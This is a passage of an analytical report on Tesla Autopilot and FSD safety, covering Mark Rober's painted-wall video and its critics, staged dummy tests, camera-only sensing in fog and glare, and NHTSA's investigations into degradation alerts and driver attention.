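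With cruise control off, a driver has to press the accelerator to hold 40 mph, and it isn't clear from Tesla's manual how emergency braking responds when the pedal is already down. If Rober kept his foot on it until the end, he may have tested a slightly different situation from one in which the driver lifts off on hearing the warning.

The fog and water runs are harder to interpret. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025) found the fog result unsurprising and called the amount of water "quite spectacular". A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 45 metres to stop from 40 mph, so even an attentive driver who could see only 30 metres ahead would have hit the dummy at that speed. But a sensible driver would have slowed to about 30 mph or less before entering the fog. The fairest criticism of the Tesla is therefore that it kept driving at 40 mph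 into something it could not see through.

The Lexus may have passed the water test without detecting the dummy, since a car that braked for any sheet of falling water would also have passed. To rule that out, Rober would have had to drive both cars through the same water with no dummy behind it, and none of the six tests did this.

The wall test lacks a similar comparison because nobody drove the Tesla at a plain white wall. In *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test*, Glon (2025) attributed the crash to the cameras seeing a road where the lidar detected a solid surface. That is plausible, but the NTSB had found after the Mountain View crash that Tesla's collision avoidance was not designed to detect a crash cushion. A car of this type might not stop for an unpainted wall either, in which case the picture had little to do with the result.

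### Was Autopilot on at the wall?

Within a day, Tesla supporters on X were claiming that Rober had never switched Autopilot on. They pointed to shots of the car's screen without the blue lines that appear when Autopilot is steering. Rober responded by posting an 18-second clip (The Express Tribune, 2025) that he called the raw footage. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* describes Rober accelerating to about 40 mph in the clip, fumbling the double tap on the stalk that engages Autopilot, and then turning it on with another try. Autopilot turns off a fraction of a second before the car reaches the wall.

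So Autopilot was on during the approach in that clip, and X eventually removed a correction that users had attached to Electrek's first article. Rober engaged Autopilot only a few seconds before the crash, which could be called too late for a fair test. But a car traveling at 40 mph, three seconds from the wall, can stop in time by braking at a steady 0.3 g, about as hard as the Teslas braked under cruise control in the IIHS trial.

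The moment Autopilot disengaged caused more argument. The YouTuber Kevin Paffrath said Rober had disengaged it himself. Rober wrote that he did not know why it had disengaged "17 frames before hitting the wall" and that his feet were not touching either pedal, Tangermann reported. He did not give the clip's frame rate, which is needed to convert frames to seconds, so the table uses the three most common rates and a speed of 40 mph. Its last column gives the impact speed if the car had started full braking when Autopilot disengaged.

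| Frame rate | Time before impact | Distance from the wall | Impact speed with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 per second | 0.71 s | 12.7 m | 22 mph |
| 30 per second | 0.57 s | 10.1 m | 27 mph |
| 60 per second | 0.28 s | 5.1 m | 34 mph |

A car needs 18 metres to stop from 40 mph, so at any of these rates it was already too late to avoid the wall when Autopilot switched off. Autopilot had been in control while a stop was still possible and had not braked, so its switching off did not cause the crash. Braking after that point could still have softened the impact, but Electrek saw no sign of emergency braking in the footage.

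The frames don't show why the system disengaged. Rober described what his feet were doing but not his hands, and some Tesla defenders argued that he had turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer. The software may instead have detected the wall at the last moment and disengaged. Emergency braking also cancels Autopilot, and it could have activated too late for any slowing to be visible in the film. The screen may also lag behind the system, in which case the disengagement happened slightly earlier than it appears. The car's log would probably show the cause and the exact timing.

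Many viewers took the timing as evidence that Tesla switches Autopilot off to escape blame. NHTSA had noticed the same timing when it investigated crashes with parked emergency vehicles, but Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, notes that the agency found no sign of bad intent. He adds that Tesla counts any crash within five seconds of disengagement as an Autopilot crash, so switching Autopilot off half a second before impact would not remove this crash from its figures.

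### Several takes and a borrowed Lexus

Rober engages Autopilot at 39 mph in the film but at 42 mph in the raw footage, presumably because the two come from different takes. If so, the raw footage proves only that Autopilot was on for one run through the wall, not that it was on for every shot in the film.

Hawkins thought it obvious that a YouTuber with 65 million followers would film more than one take. That is a fair answer to the charge of fakery, but multiple takes can still distort a result. If a car fails a fraction f of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in n takes is

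1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A car that fails one run in five has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five takes, so a film-maker who shows only the most dramatic take can make it look as if it always fails, without faking anything. If the Tesla went through the wall every time, showing all the takes would have strengthened Rober's case.

Critics also noticed that the hole in the wall had a suspiciously neat cartoon outline. Hawkins took this to mean that someone had cut the foam beforehand, which suggests that Rober expected the car to go through, but not that he helped it do so. If anything, cuts in the foam would have added another visual cue that the road was a picture.

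Luminar, which supplied the Lexus, had an interest in the outcome and posted links to the film on its social media accounts the day it came out. Two days later its shares rose 27% while Tesla's fell 4.8%, according to Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*. In his notes to the film, Rober thanks the company for the vehicle and states that "no compensation was given, and this is not a paid promotion". Luminar declined to comment, and Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg News.

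Even if Luminar had paid, that would not explain why the Tesla hit the dummy, because the Tesla was Rober's own. Luminar's involvement matters more for the Lexus, a prototype prepared by Luminar, which makes its sensor. The prototype's performance is weak evidence about cars that people can buy, and outsiders cannot check how readily its software brakes. The choice of tests matters too, because one would expect lidar to have the advantage in fog, falling water and glare, and against a painted surface, and no test counted unnecessary stops.

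### Autopilot or FSD

Rober's title refers to a "self driving car", but neither car was one. Many Tesla owners objected that he should at least have used FSD (Supervised). Brad Templeton (2025), who writes about self-driving cars, argued that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such situations and that Rober had worked hard to test "something that stopped mattering years ago".

Whether this objection succeeds depends on which claim the film is meant to support. NHTSA's Autopilot recall alone covered an estimated two million cars, and Autopilot's behavior in fog matters a great deal to their owners. But Rober also made a claim about cameras in general, and to support it he needed to test the best camera system available. Hawkins replied that FSD uses the same cameras as Autopilot and could have made the same mistake. FSD could also have avoided it, since better software can extract more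 information from the same images. According to Shop4Tesla, a seller of Tesla accessories, Rober later called the difference between the two systems "insignificant".

### Kyle Paul's wall

Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner and YouTuber, checked this within about a week. He printed a picture of a road, propped it against a truck on a closed course and drove at it with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes the runs.

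Paul's 2022 Model Y had Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. The car did not slow for the wall on any attempt, and Paul braked hard each time because hitting the truck would have wrecked the car. He then crept forward to see when the car would detect the wall. According to Futurism, he said it was "starting to see its own shadow on the wall" and detected the wall itself only when it was almost touching. In an interview reported by Carscoops, Rober suggested that the parking sensors may have detected the wall at that point.

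Paul also brought a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 computer, better cameras and FSD version 13.2.8. The wall appeared on its screen well in advance, and the truck stopped by itself every time.

Rober was therefore right that changing from Autopilot to FSD would make no difference, but only for the older car. The Cybertruck's result shows that cameras alone can detect a painted wall, at least one like Paul's. This weakens the strongest reading of Rober's film, that no camera system can detect such a wall.

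Paul's comparison doesn't show why the two vehicles behaved differently, because he changed the vehicle, cameras, computer and software at once. The light was different too. MotorBiscuit noted that the Cybertruck made its runs in the evening, and de la Torre thought the dim light and the poorer quality of Paul's print had probably made the wall easier to spot. The simplest check would have been to run the Model Y again right after the Cybertruck, at the same wall in the same light. Supercar Blondie reports a Paul test in which a 2024 Model Y with Hardware 4 also stopped repeatedly, which would at least rule out the Cybertruck's height and shape as the explanation.

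Supporters also pointed out that the older Model Y was not running the latest software for its computer. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) suggested that version 12.6.3 might do better, while Dnistran doubted that an update would matter much in this test. Paul could have checked by installing the update and driving at the wall again.

Paul also ended each Model Y run by braking himself, before emergency braking could have activated at the last moment. His runs show that FSD did not slow for the wall, but they don't prove that the car would have hit it at full speed. His slow approach makes that likely, because a system that can't detect a wall from a couple of metres away won't brake for it.

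More importantly, Paul repeated the wrong test. Carscoops pointed out that he did not use a dummy, fog or water. Drivers do meet pedestrians in fog and heavy rain, and Rober's results in those conditions remained unchallenged while both sides argued about the painted wall.

### The child-dummy campaigns

Hawkins notes that before Rober's film, Luminar had staged comparisons with Teslas to promote lidar over cameras. Glon recalls a 2022 clip in which a Model Y failed to detect a dummy standing in the road at night. AAA's 2019 tests are better evidence of that weakness, since all four cars, each from a different maker, missed a pedestrian dummy at night. The tests also suggest that the problem was not limited to Tesla.

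The Dawn Project, Dan O'Dowd's campaign group, released its film of a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies in the summer of 2022. Tesla demanded that the group take it down. Dinna Eskin, the company's deputy general counsel, wrote in a letter dated August 11 that the tests "misuse and misrepresent the capabilities of Tesla's technology" and ignored the work of independent agencies, Fortune reported. By then the film had about a million views.

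Eskin had a reasonable point about independent testing. Organisations like AAA use calibrated dummies, whereas a campaign group can use any mannequin. If a car hits an unusual mannequin, the software may have failed to recognise a human shape, or it may have correctly classified the object as not a person. The car should avoid the object in either case, but only the first error would put a real child in the same danger. Rober's Tesla stopped for a mannequin whenever Autopilot was on and the view was clear, so a Tesla can detect at least some shop dummies.

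Letters from lawyers can't show that a test was wrong, though. Tesla could have repeated the runs itself and published the car's data, which would have settled whether FSD was ever engaged.

Some Tesla owners, many of them shareholders, tried to rebut the film by driving at real children, and YouTube's moderators intervened. These tests were dangerous and could prove almost nothing, because a car that hit the child in one of every twenty runs would still pass a single run 95% of the time.

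In 2025 the Dawn Project added a school bus to the scene. A Tesla on FSD drove past the stopped bus and hit a child dummy that crossed the road in front of the car. This demonstration is better designed than one with a dummy standing alone on a track, because it tests whether the car stops for the bus as well as whether it brakes for the child. Failing to stop for the bus is the more serious fault. A child who steps out from behind a bus may appear too late for any car to brake in time, but American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and a car that obeyed this rule would already have been stationary.

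O'Dowd's business and political interests are a reason to ask how many runs the group made and whether it published all of them. They don't change what the car did, and neither does Luminar's share price.

### What one staged run can establish

A single genuine failure disproves the claim that a Tesla always stops for a child in the road, and it can alert engineers to a problem they had not looked for.

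A film of one failed run is very weak evidence about how often the failure happens. By the usual 5% threshold, one failure in one attempt rules out only failure rates below 5%, so the car could fail anywhere from one run in twenty to every run. If the tester made several attempts and showed only one, the film doesn't rule out even those lower rates. InsideEVs reported that AAA's four cars in 2019 avoided the same dummy at 20 mph on some tries and hit it on others. A film of a single run could have supported either side, depending on which run was shown.

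The danger on real roads also depends on how often drivers meet the situation. It is roughly

encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter

Drivers practically never encounter a painted wall across a road, so even a car that fails to stop for one every time is no more dangerous for it. They do occasionally encounter a pedestrian in fog, where even a modest failure rate could kill people. A staged run gives at best a rough idea of how often a car fails in a situation, and no information about how often that situation occurs on real roads.

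A comparison between cars needs few runs if the difference is as stark as the one in Rober's test. Suppose the Tesla and the Lexus each made ten runs through the fog, and the Tesla hit the dummy every time while the Lexus never did. If the two cars were equally likely to fail, ten failures in twenty runs would all fall on the Tesla by chance only about once in 185,000 such trials. With one run each, a single failure would fall on the Tesla half the time.

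### A test both sides could accept

Hagerty's motoring newsletter *Never Stop Driving #137* covered both Rober's wall and Paul's, and asked, "What's the right way to test these systems? Damned if I know." Professional testers have already worked out much of the answer. In 2018, IIHS ran its cars with cruise control off and then on, and stated which software each Tesla was using (version 8.1 in the Model 3 and 7.1 in the Model S). Doing the same would have prevented much of the argument over Rober's film.

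*High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) reports 148 runs in five Model 3s over four calendar years. The researchers drove towards four kinds of stationary vehicle target, one of them a real car with its brake lights on, at seven speeds from 35 to 80 mph, by day and by night. These conditions make 56 combinations, so even a programme this large would average fewer than three runs for each if it covered them all, before allowing for different cars and software. A protocol for settling a dispute should cover fewer situations and repeat each one more often.

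Tesla and its critics could start by agreeing on the obstacles, speeds, number of runs and what counts as a pass, and publish these terms before testing begins. A neutral body such as IIHS or Euro NCAP could buy the cars from ordinary dealers. Tesla's supporters want the newest hardware and software tested, while its critics care about the older cars still on the road, so the testers should include both new and older cars. They would also need to do some runs that none of the film-makers appears to have done.

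| Comparison | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Same obstacle with emergency braking alone, then Autopilot, then FSD | Which system missed it |
| Same fog or water with no dummy | Whether a car that stopped had detected the dummy |
| Same wall, painted and plain | Whether the picture fooled the car |
| Older and newer cars in alternate runs | Whether the light or the hardware made the difference |
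| Attentive people driving the same course | Whether a careful driver would have stopped |

The last comparison matters because Rober said people would notice the wall's "minor visual inconsistencies" and not hit it. He may well be right, but he didn't test it, and a test would need drivers who don't know about the wall. Volunteers could drive the course in a simulator, or on the track with a foam wall and an instructor who has a second brake pedal.

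In the runs with emergency braking alone, a robot should hold the accelerator and release it at the collision warning, as an alert driver would. In the other runs, cameras should film the driver's hands and feet together with the screen, and the testers should publish the frame rate. They should measure how far a person can see through the fog, since "heavy fog" could mean visibility of 20 metres or 100. Each car should be free to slow down before it reaches the fog. For every run, including the spoiled ones, the testers should publish the car's log, the point where braking began and the speed at impact. Ten runs per combination would be enough to show a contrast like the one in Rober's film. If a car passed all ten, the testers could say only that it probably fails less than about a quarter of the time.

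## Are cameras enough in glare, fog and dust?

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla on FSD struck and killed a pedestrian after driving into an area of poor visibility. NHTSA is investigating this crash and eight others in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and the inquiry has revived an old argument about Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone.

Two separate failures can occur in such a crash. The cameras may not pick up the hazard, or the software may not detect that the cameras no longer provide a usable picture. The obvious remedy for the first is to add another kind of sensor. The second is a failure of degradation detection, which a car with only cameras could in principle avoid. If the software detects that the cameras can see only 40 metres ahead, it can slow the car down or alert the driver.

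### Why Tesla removed the radar

Tesla dropped forward radar in May 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them.

Musk argues that a second sensor creates ambiguity. If the radar detects something solid ahead and the cameras show open road, the software has to choose which reading to use, and it may choose wrongly. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor.

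Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines it with the first. Musk is right that a poor one can make a car worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that in clear weather the cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 20. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle, as the 2015 Model S did, will miss about one in 20, which is far worse than cameras alone. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle will miss only one in 20,000 if the errors are independent, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both.

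Suppose that in fog the cameras miss one obstacle in five, while the radar still misses one in 20. If those misses are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only one in 100. This is the critics' case for independent sensors. Adding more cameras would not have the same effect, because the fog would degrade them all at once.

The best approach is to weight each sensor by how well it is working at the time. Even with radar, the software would therefore have to detect when the cameras are degraded, but radar would make this easier. If the radar is steadily tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the cameras are probably degraded.

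Musk also told Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Lambert, a persistent critic of Tesla, pointed him to some that did, and says they are now common. By that account, the two sides disagree more about the hardware than the principle. Musk's objection was strong against radars that could not tell a truck from an overhead sign, but it weakens as radars improve. Cost may also be a weaker objection now. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that AI generated from public information, puts the price of a lidar in China in the thousands of yuan and says that cars in the 100,000-yuan class (about $14,000) now carry them.

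### How the raters responded

When Tesla removed the radar, NHTSA removed the check marks on its website that credited new Model 3s and Model Ys with collision warning and emergency braking. IIHS and Consumer Reports suspended their top safety endorsements of the Model 3. None of the three had seen a camera-only car fail, but their existing results came from cars with radar, so they had no basis for assuming that cameras alone worked as well.

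IIHS then tested the camera-only car and restored its award that summer. Consumer Reports did the same, and NHTSA later restored its credit. The Model Y that did well in the 2026 NHTSA and IIHS tests had no radar.

The restored credit is good evidence that cameras are enough for emergency braking in clear air. But the raters did not test in fog or dust, so it has little bearing on the nine crashes.

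### What fog and glare do to each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light, so an object's contrast with its background fades with distance. In even fog by day, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is roughly

e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left and a person can barely make out a dark object. With visibility of 100 metres, a dark truck keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and about 1% at 150.

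A camera system that could pick up a tenth of the contrast a person needs would detect the truck at about 177 metres, so cameras can outperform the driver's eyes in fog. But the gains shrink quickly, and a system a hundred times as sensitive as a person would reach only about 250 metres.

Fog barely weakens car radar, whose waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Lidar uses infrared light, which fog scatters much as it does visible light, so lidar, like cameras, loses range as fog thickens. Rober's lidar car still stopped for the dummy in his fog and water tests, while his Tesla did not.

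Glare affects cameras but not radar. A low sun can overload part of the image, and light scattering off a dirty windscreen washes out the rest. An overloaded pixel gives the same maximum reading whatever is in front of it, so software can't recover the missing detail.

Tesla's emergency braking is the last-moment backup for FSD, but it relies on the same cameras, so glare, fog and dust can degrade both. A separate sensor could leave the car with one working safeguard when the cameras fail.

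### Degradation detection, step by step

The software first has to recognise that the picture is poor. This is difficult because it may report no obstacles whether the road is empty or the image is fogged. It needs other signs of a poor image, such as washed-out areas, lane lines that fade too close to the car, or falling confidence in its classifications.

The car then has to judge whether the problem matters. Sun flickering between trees may spoil a few frames and do no harm, but a dust cloud across the road could hide a stopped car. If the problem is serious, the car should slow down, alert the driver, or do both before handing over control. The driver then has to look up, work out what is wrong and act.

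Euro NCAP gave the 2025 Model S full marks for warning of a blocked sensor. A blocked camera is an easier case than fog or glare because it stays blocked, while fog can thicken gradually and glare can come and go within seconds.

For a driver to stop without contact, the alert has to come at least this long before impact:

t + v/(2a)

t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed and a is the braking rate. The table uses full braking on a dry road and reaction times of 1.5 seconds for an attentive driver and 3 seconds for one who has to look up and take in the situation.

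| Speed | Latest useful alert, attentive driver | Latest useful alert, slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 2.5 s (45 m) | 4.0 s (72 m) |
| 55 mph | 2.9 s (71 m) | 4.4 s (108 m) |
| 70 mph | 3.3 s (103 m) | 4.8 s (150 m) |

If the alert sounds one second before impact, neither driver will have touched the brake, and the car will hit at full speed unless it brakes by itself.

A car can time a collision warning to an obstacle it is tracking, but a degradation alert has to cover obstacles the car may not detect. The alert therefore has to come when the camera image deteriorates, even though most of the time nothing will be hidden ahead. Drivers will put up with an unnecessary alert more readily than an unnecessary emergency stop, so Tesla can set a lower threshold for the alert than for emergency braking. If the threshold is very low, however, drivers will learn to ignore the alert.

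Slowing down is often better than an alert alone, because fog limits the driver's view too. If FSD hands over at 70 mph with visibility of 50 metres, the driver takes control of a car that is already going too fast.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its inquiry, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use. The inquiry covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter sent that November, limited the inquiry to conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear". This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

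The letter described the alleged defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". By March 18, 2026, when NHTSA closed PE24031 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, it had narrowed the allegation to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The change matters for the argument about radar because NHTSA is concerned that FSD carries on without detecting the problem or telling the driver in time. NHTSA does not allege that a car is defective because its cameras can't see through fog, so Tesla can't answer the concern by pointing out that every sensor has limits.

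The engineering analysis, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million cars. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes this kind of analysis as a requirement before a recall. NHTSA can also close the case when the analysis ends.

By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. An alert that late would barely help the driver, given the arithmetic above.

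Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, according to NHTSA, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The system also either did not detect that its view had degraded or did not alert the driver in time.

These additional crashes are also the best evidence in the inquiry that radar might have helped. Even Tesla's old radar was good at tracking a moving vehicle ahead, though it would have been less reliable if that vehicle had already stopped. The fatal crash is weaker evidence for the old radar, because pedestrians return faint echoes and move slowly.

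#### What Tesla's update might have changed

Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in 2021. It began updating the feature on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. The timing suggests the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not say so.

Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Even on the most favourable reading, it would not have changed the other six. Tesla has an interest in making the update look effective, but also a legal reason for caution, because saying that new software would have prevented a crash comes close to admitting that the old software was defective. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

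NHTSA is concerned about the updated version too. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

#### Why nine is probably too low

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes on FSD consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to under-report crashes for part of the period. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, NHTSA said it had found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

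Nine is therefore best treated as a minimum. Judging how dangerous FSD is in fog would also require knowing how far the cars drove in it, and people driving themselves crash in fog and glare too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving, but not for mileage by weather. Investigators can still find a fault in the warning system by examining what happened before each impact, which doesn't require knowing how often such crashes occur.

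### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. Many of them relate to one of three questions.

| Question | Information NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Can the cameras detect the hazard? | The greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Does the software detect that they can't? | Its counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and the conditions it cannot recognise |
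| Does the driver find out in time? | The time from the first view of the obscured area to recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement |

NHTSA also asked for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 switch to cameras, and for comparisons between versions of the system. If Tesla ran the same tests with and without radar, the results would be the most direct evidence of how the change affected performance.

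On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described **direct photon counting** as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. A digital camera normally processes its sensor readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which loses some differences in very bright or dark areas. With photon counting, the software uses the raw readings instead. This could recover a good deal of detail, including faint contrast in fog, but not from a pixel that is already overloaded, so "eliminates" is a strong claim. NHTSA is asking Tesla which cars have it, how they perform in poor visibility, whether it would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the triggers for its degradation software to suit the new method.

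Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the first stage of the inquiry. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports. The document is not public. Electrek wrote that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis in favour of radar, but that is a guess based on the title, which is not evidence of what Tesla knew.

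NHTSA has asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, including the error counts and any trade-offs Tesla observed. The counts would show whether Tesla had improved the software or only raised the braking threshold, which could make the car slower to brake for a real vehicle in glare.

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road or a phone can easily miss a yellow message on a screen but would still hear a chime. The change may be reasonable if the old alert sounded so often that drivers ignored it, or if it was as urgent for mild glare as for an emergency. NHTSA has asked for the studies and measurements behind the decision. Without them, removing the sound looks like a mistake, especially since the agency's main complaint is that drivers learn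 of the problem too late.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk about what FSD can do.

### Still unresolved in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and the next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", false braking and the details of individual crashes. The August deadline still applied to the requests about alert timing and the missing chime.

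As of December 5, 2026, Tesla's answers were not public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry. Much of the material may stay private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them and that "nefarious actors" could smear its brand. Tesla made a similar request in March 2026 for data on eight crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Protecting software details is a normal commercial concern, but NHTSA could publish the time between the last alert and each impact without giving competitors much help. Those nine numbers would do a lot to settle the dispute over warnings.

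Tesla began sending FSD V15 to early-access users in November 2026 and says it has cut critical driver interventions 25-fold, though Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline. Even if the figure is right, it may not apply to fog. For example, if two of every 100 critical interventions used to happen in poor visibility, the total could fall from 100 to four with those two unchanged. 试驾备忘录 reports that V15 also changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather, which would help in poor visibility if it works.

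Slowing down in poor visibility is even more important for Tesla's driverless taxis, because nobody is at the wheel to respond to an alert and the car has to slow down or stop safely on its own. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reported that NHTSA asked in May 2025, before the service opened in Austin, how the cars would operate in reduced visibility. If Tesla's software can reliably slow or stop a taxi in those conditions, there is little reason for a customer's car to stay at full speed in fog and wait for the driver to respond.

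## Can a supervising driver be relied on as the backup?

An alert about fog or a truck helps only if the driver looks up and brakes. Tesla's defence assumes that the driver is watching closely enough to act within a few seconds. NHTSA spent nearly three years checking that assumption against crash records and concluded that Tesla had done too little to ensure drivers were paying that much attention.

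### Why attention fades as the system improves

Automatic steering prevents the drift that would make a distracted driver look up. Drivers who look at a phone for five seconds and find the car still in its lane learn that looking away is safe, as it nearly always is, and they relax. AgriNews (2023) reported that studies show people who start using automation tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention.

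Better software makes it harder to rely on the driver as the backup, because the driver has to step in less often. Someone who drives 50 miles a day and has to intervene once every 1,000 miles will do so about every three weeks. If the software improves to one intervention every 100,000 miles, the same driver will intervene about once every five and a half years, and may have only three seconds to do it.

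The number of crashes per mile is roughly

f × m

where f is how often per mile the car misses a hazard and m is the share of those misses that the driver also fails to catch. If an update cuts f to a tenth but drivers relax so much that m rises from 2% to 20%, the cars crash exactly as often as before. Improvement pays off eventually, because m can't exceed 100% and a car that misses few enough hazards is safe with nobody watching. Until then, a car can be good enough to lose its driver's attention and still need it.

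### How the car checks for attention

Tesla first relied on a sensor that measures twisting force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers no force for a set time, the car shows a message, then sounds a chime, and eventually makes the driver take over. AgriNews noted that some drivers found the sensor easy to fool, since a weight hung on one side of the wheel also twists it. The sensor may not register hands that rest evenly on both sides. A driver can also hold the wheel while reading a message instead of watching the road.

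The cabin camera above the rear-view mirror can detect inattention and sound an alert reminding the driver to watch the road, according to Insurance Journal (2022). This comes closer to measuring attention, although no camera can tell whether someone facing forward is thinking about the road. That summer, NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence it used to decide how long drivers may keep their hands off the wheel before a warning.

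Lockout, the final step, punishes only the inattention that the sensors catch.

### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit police cars, fire engines and other vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier crash. The inquiry covered 11 collisions at first and 16 by June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla designed Autosteer for.

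NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the first responder scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph travels about 250 metres in that time. The collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half. All eleven drivers for whom NHTSA had detailed data had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

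Only two of the drivers received an attention alert in the five minutes before the crash. NHTSA inferred that the drivers may have been complying with Tesla's monitoring as designed. This is the most damaging part of the 2022 findings because it suggests that drivers could satisfy Tesla's check and still fail to respond to a fire engine in front of them. Stricter penalties for ignoring alerts would have done little, since few of these drivers received any.

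### Autopilot ending before impact

NHTSA also found that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second" before the first impact. Many viewers of Rober's film interpreted the same timing as an attempt to escape blame.

The timing alone doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to shut off before a crash to avoid blame. Emergency braking cancels Autopilot, and it activated in about half of these crashes. A driver who grabs the wheel or brakes hard also cancels it. Both are most likely in the last second, when the danger has become obvious, so Autopilot would often shut off then anyway.

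Switching Autopilot off just before impact also wouldn't hide a crash from NHTSA, because the agency's follow-up inquiry counts any crash in which the system was on during the preceding 30 seconds. Better evidence of concealment would be code that turns Autopilot off when a crash is imminent and has no other purpose, or a case in which Tesla told investigators that Autopilot was off at impact without saying that it had been steering a second earlier.

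Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A supervising driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would not have had time to brake unless they had already noticed the danger.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. Those 489 also include 75 crashes with the test version of FSD. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups.

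| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit more slowly |
| Low grip | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road with Autosteer on |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer, and the car left the road |

All 13 fatal crashes in these groups were frontal, and they killed 14 people. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, much as two earlier Teslas had in Florida. In March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash and could have avoided the North Carolina crash or made it less severe.

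Drivers can override Autosteer by accident because Tesla's attention check requires them to apply some force to the wheel, and too much force turns Autosteer off. Cruise control stays on, so the car holds its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 crashes that followed accidental overrides in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate this.

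| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

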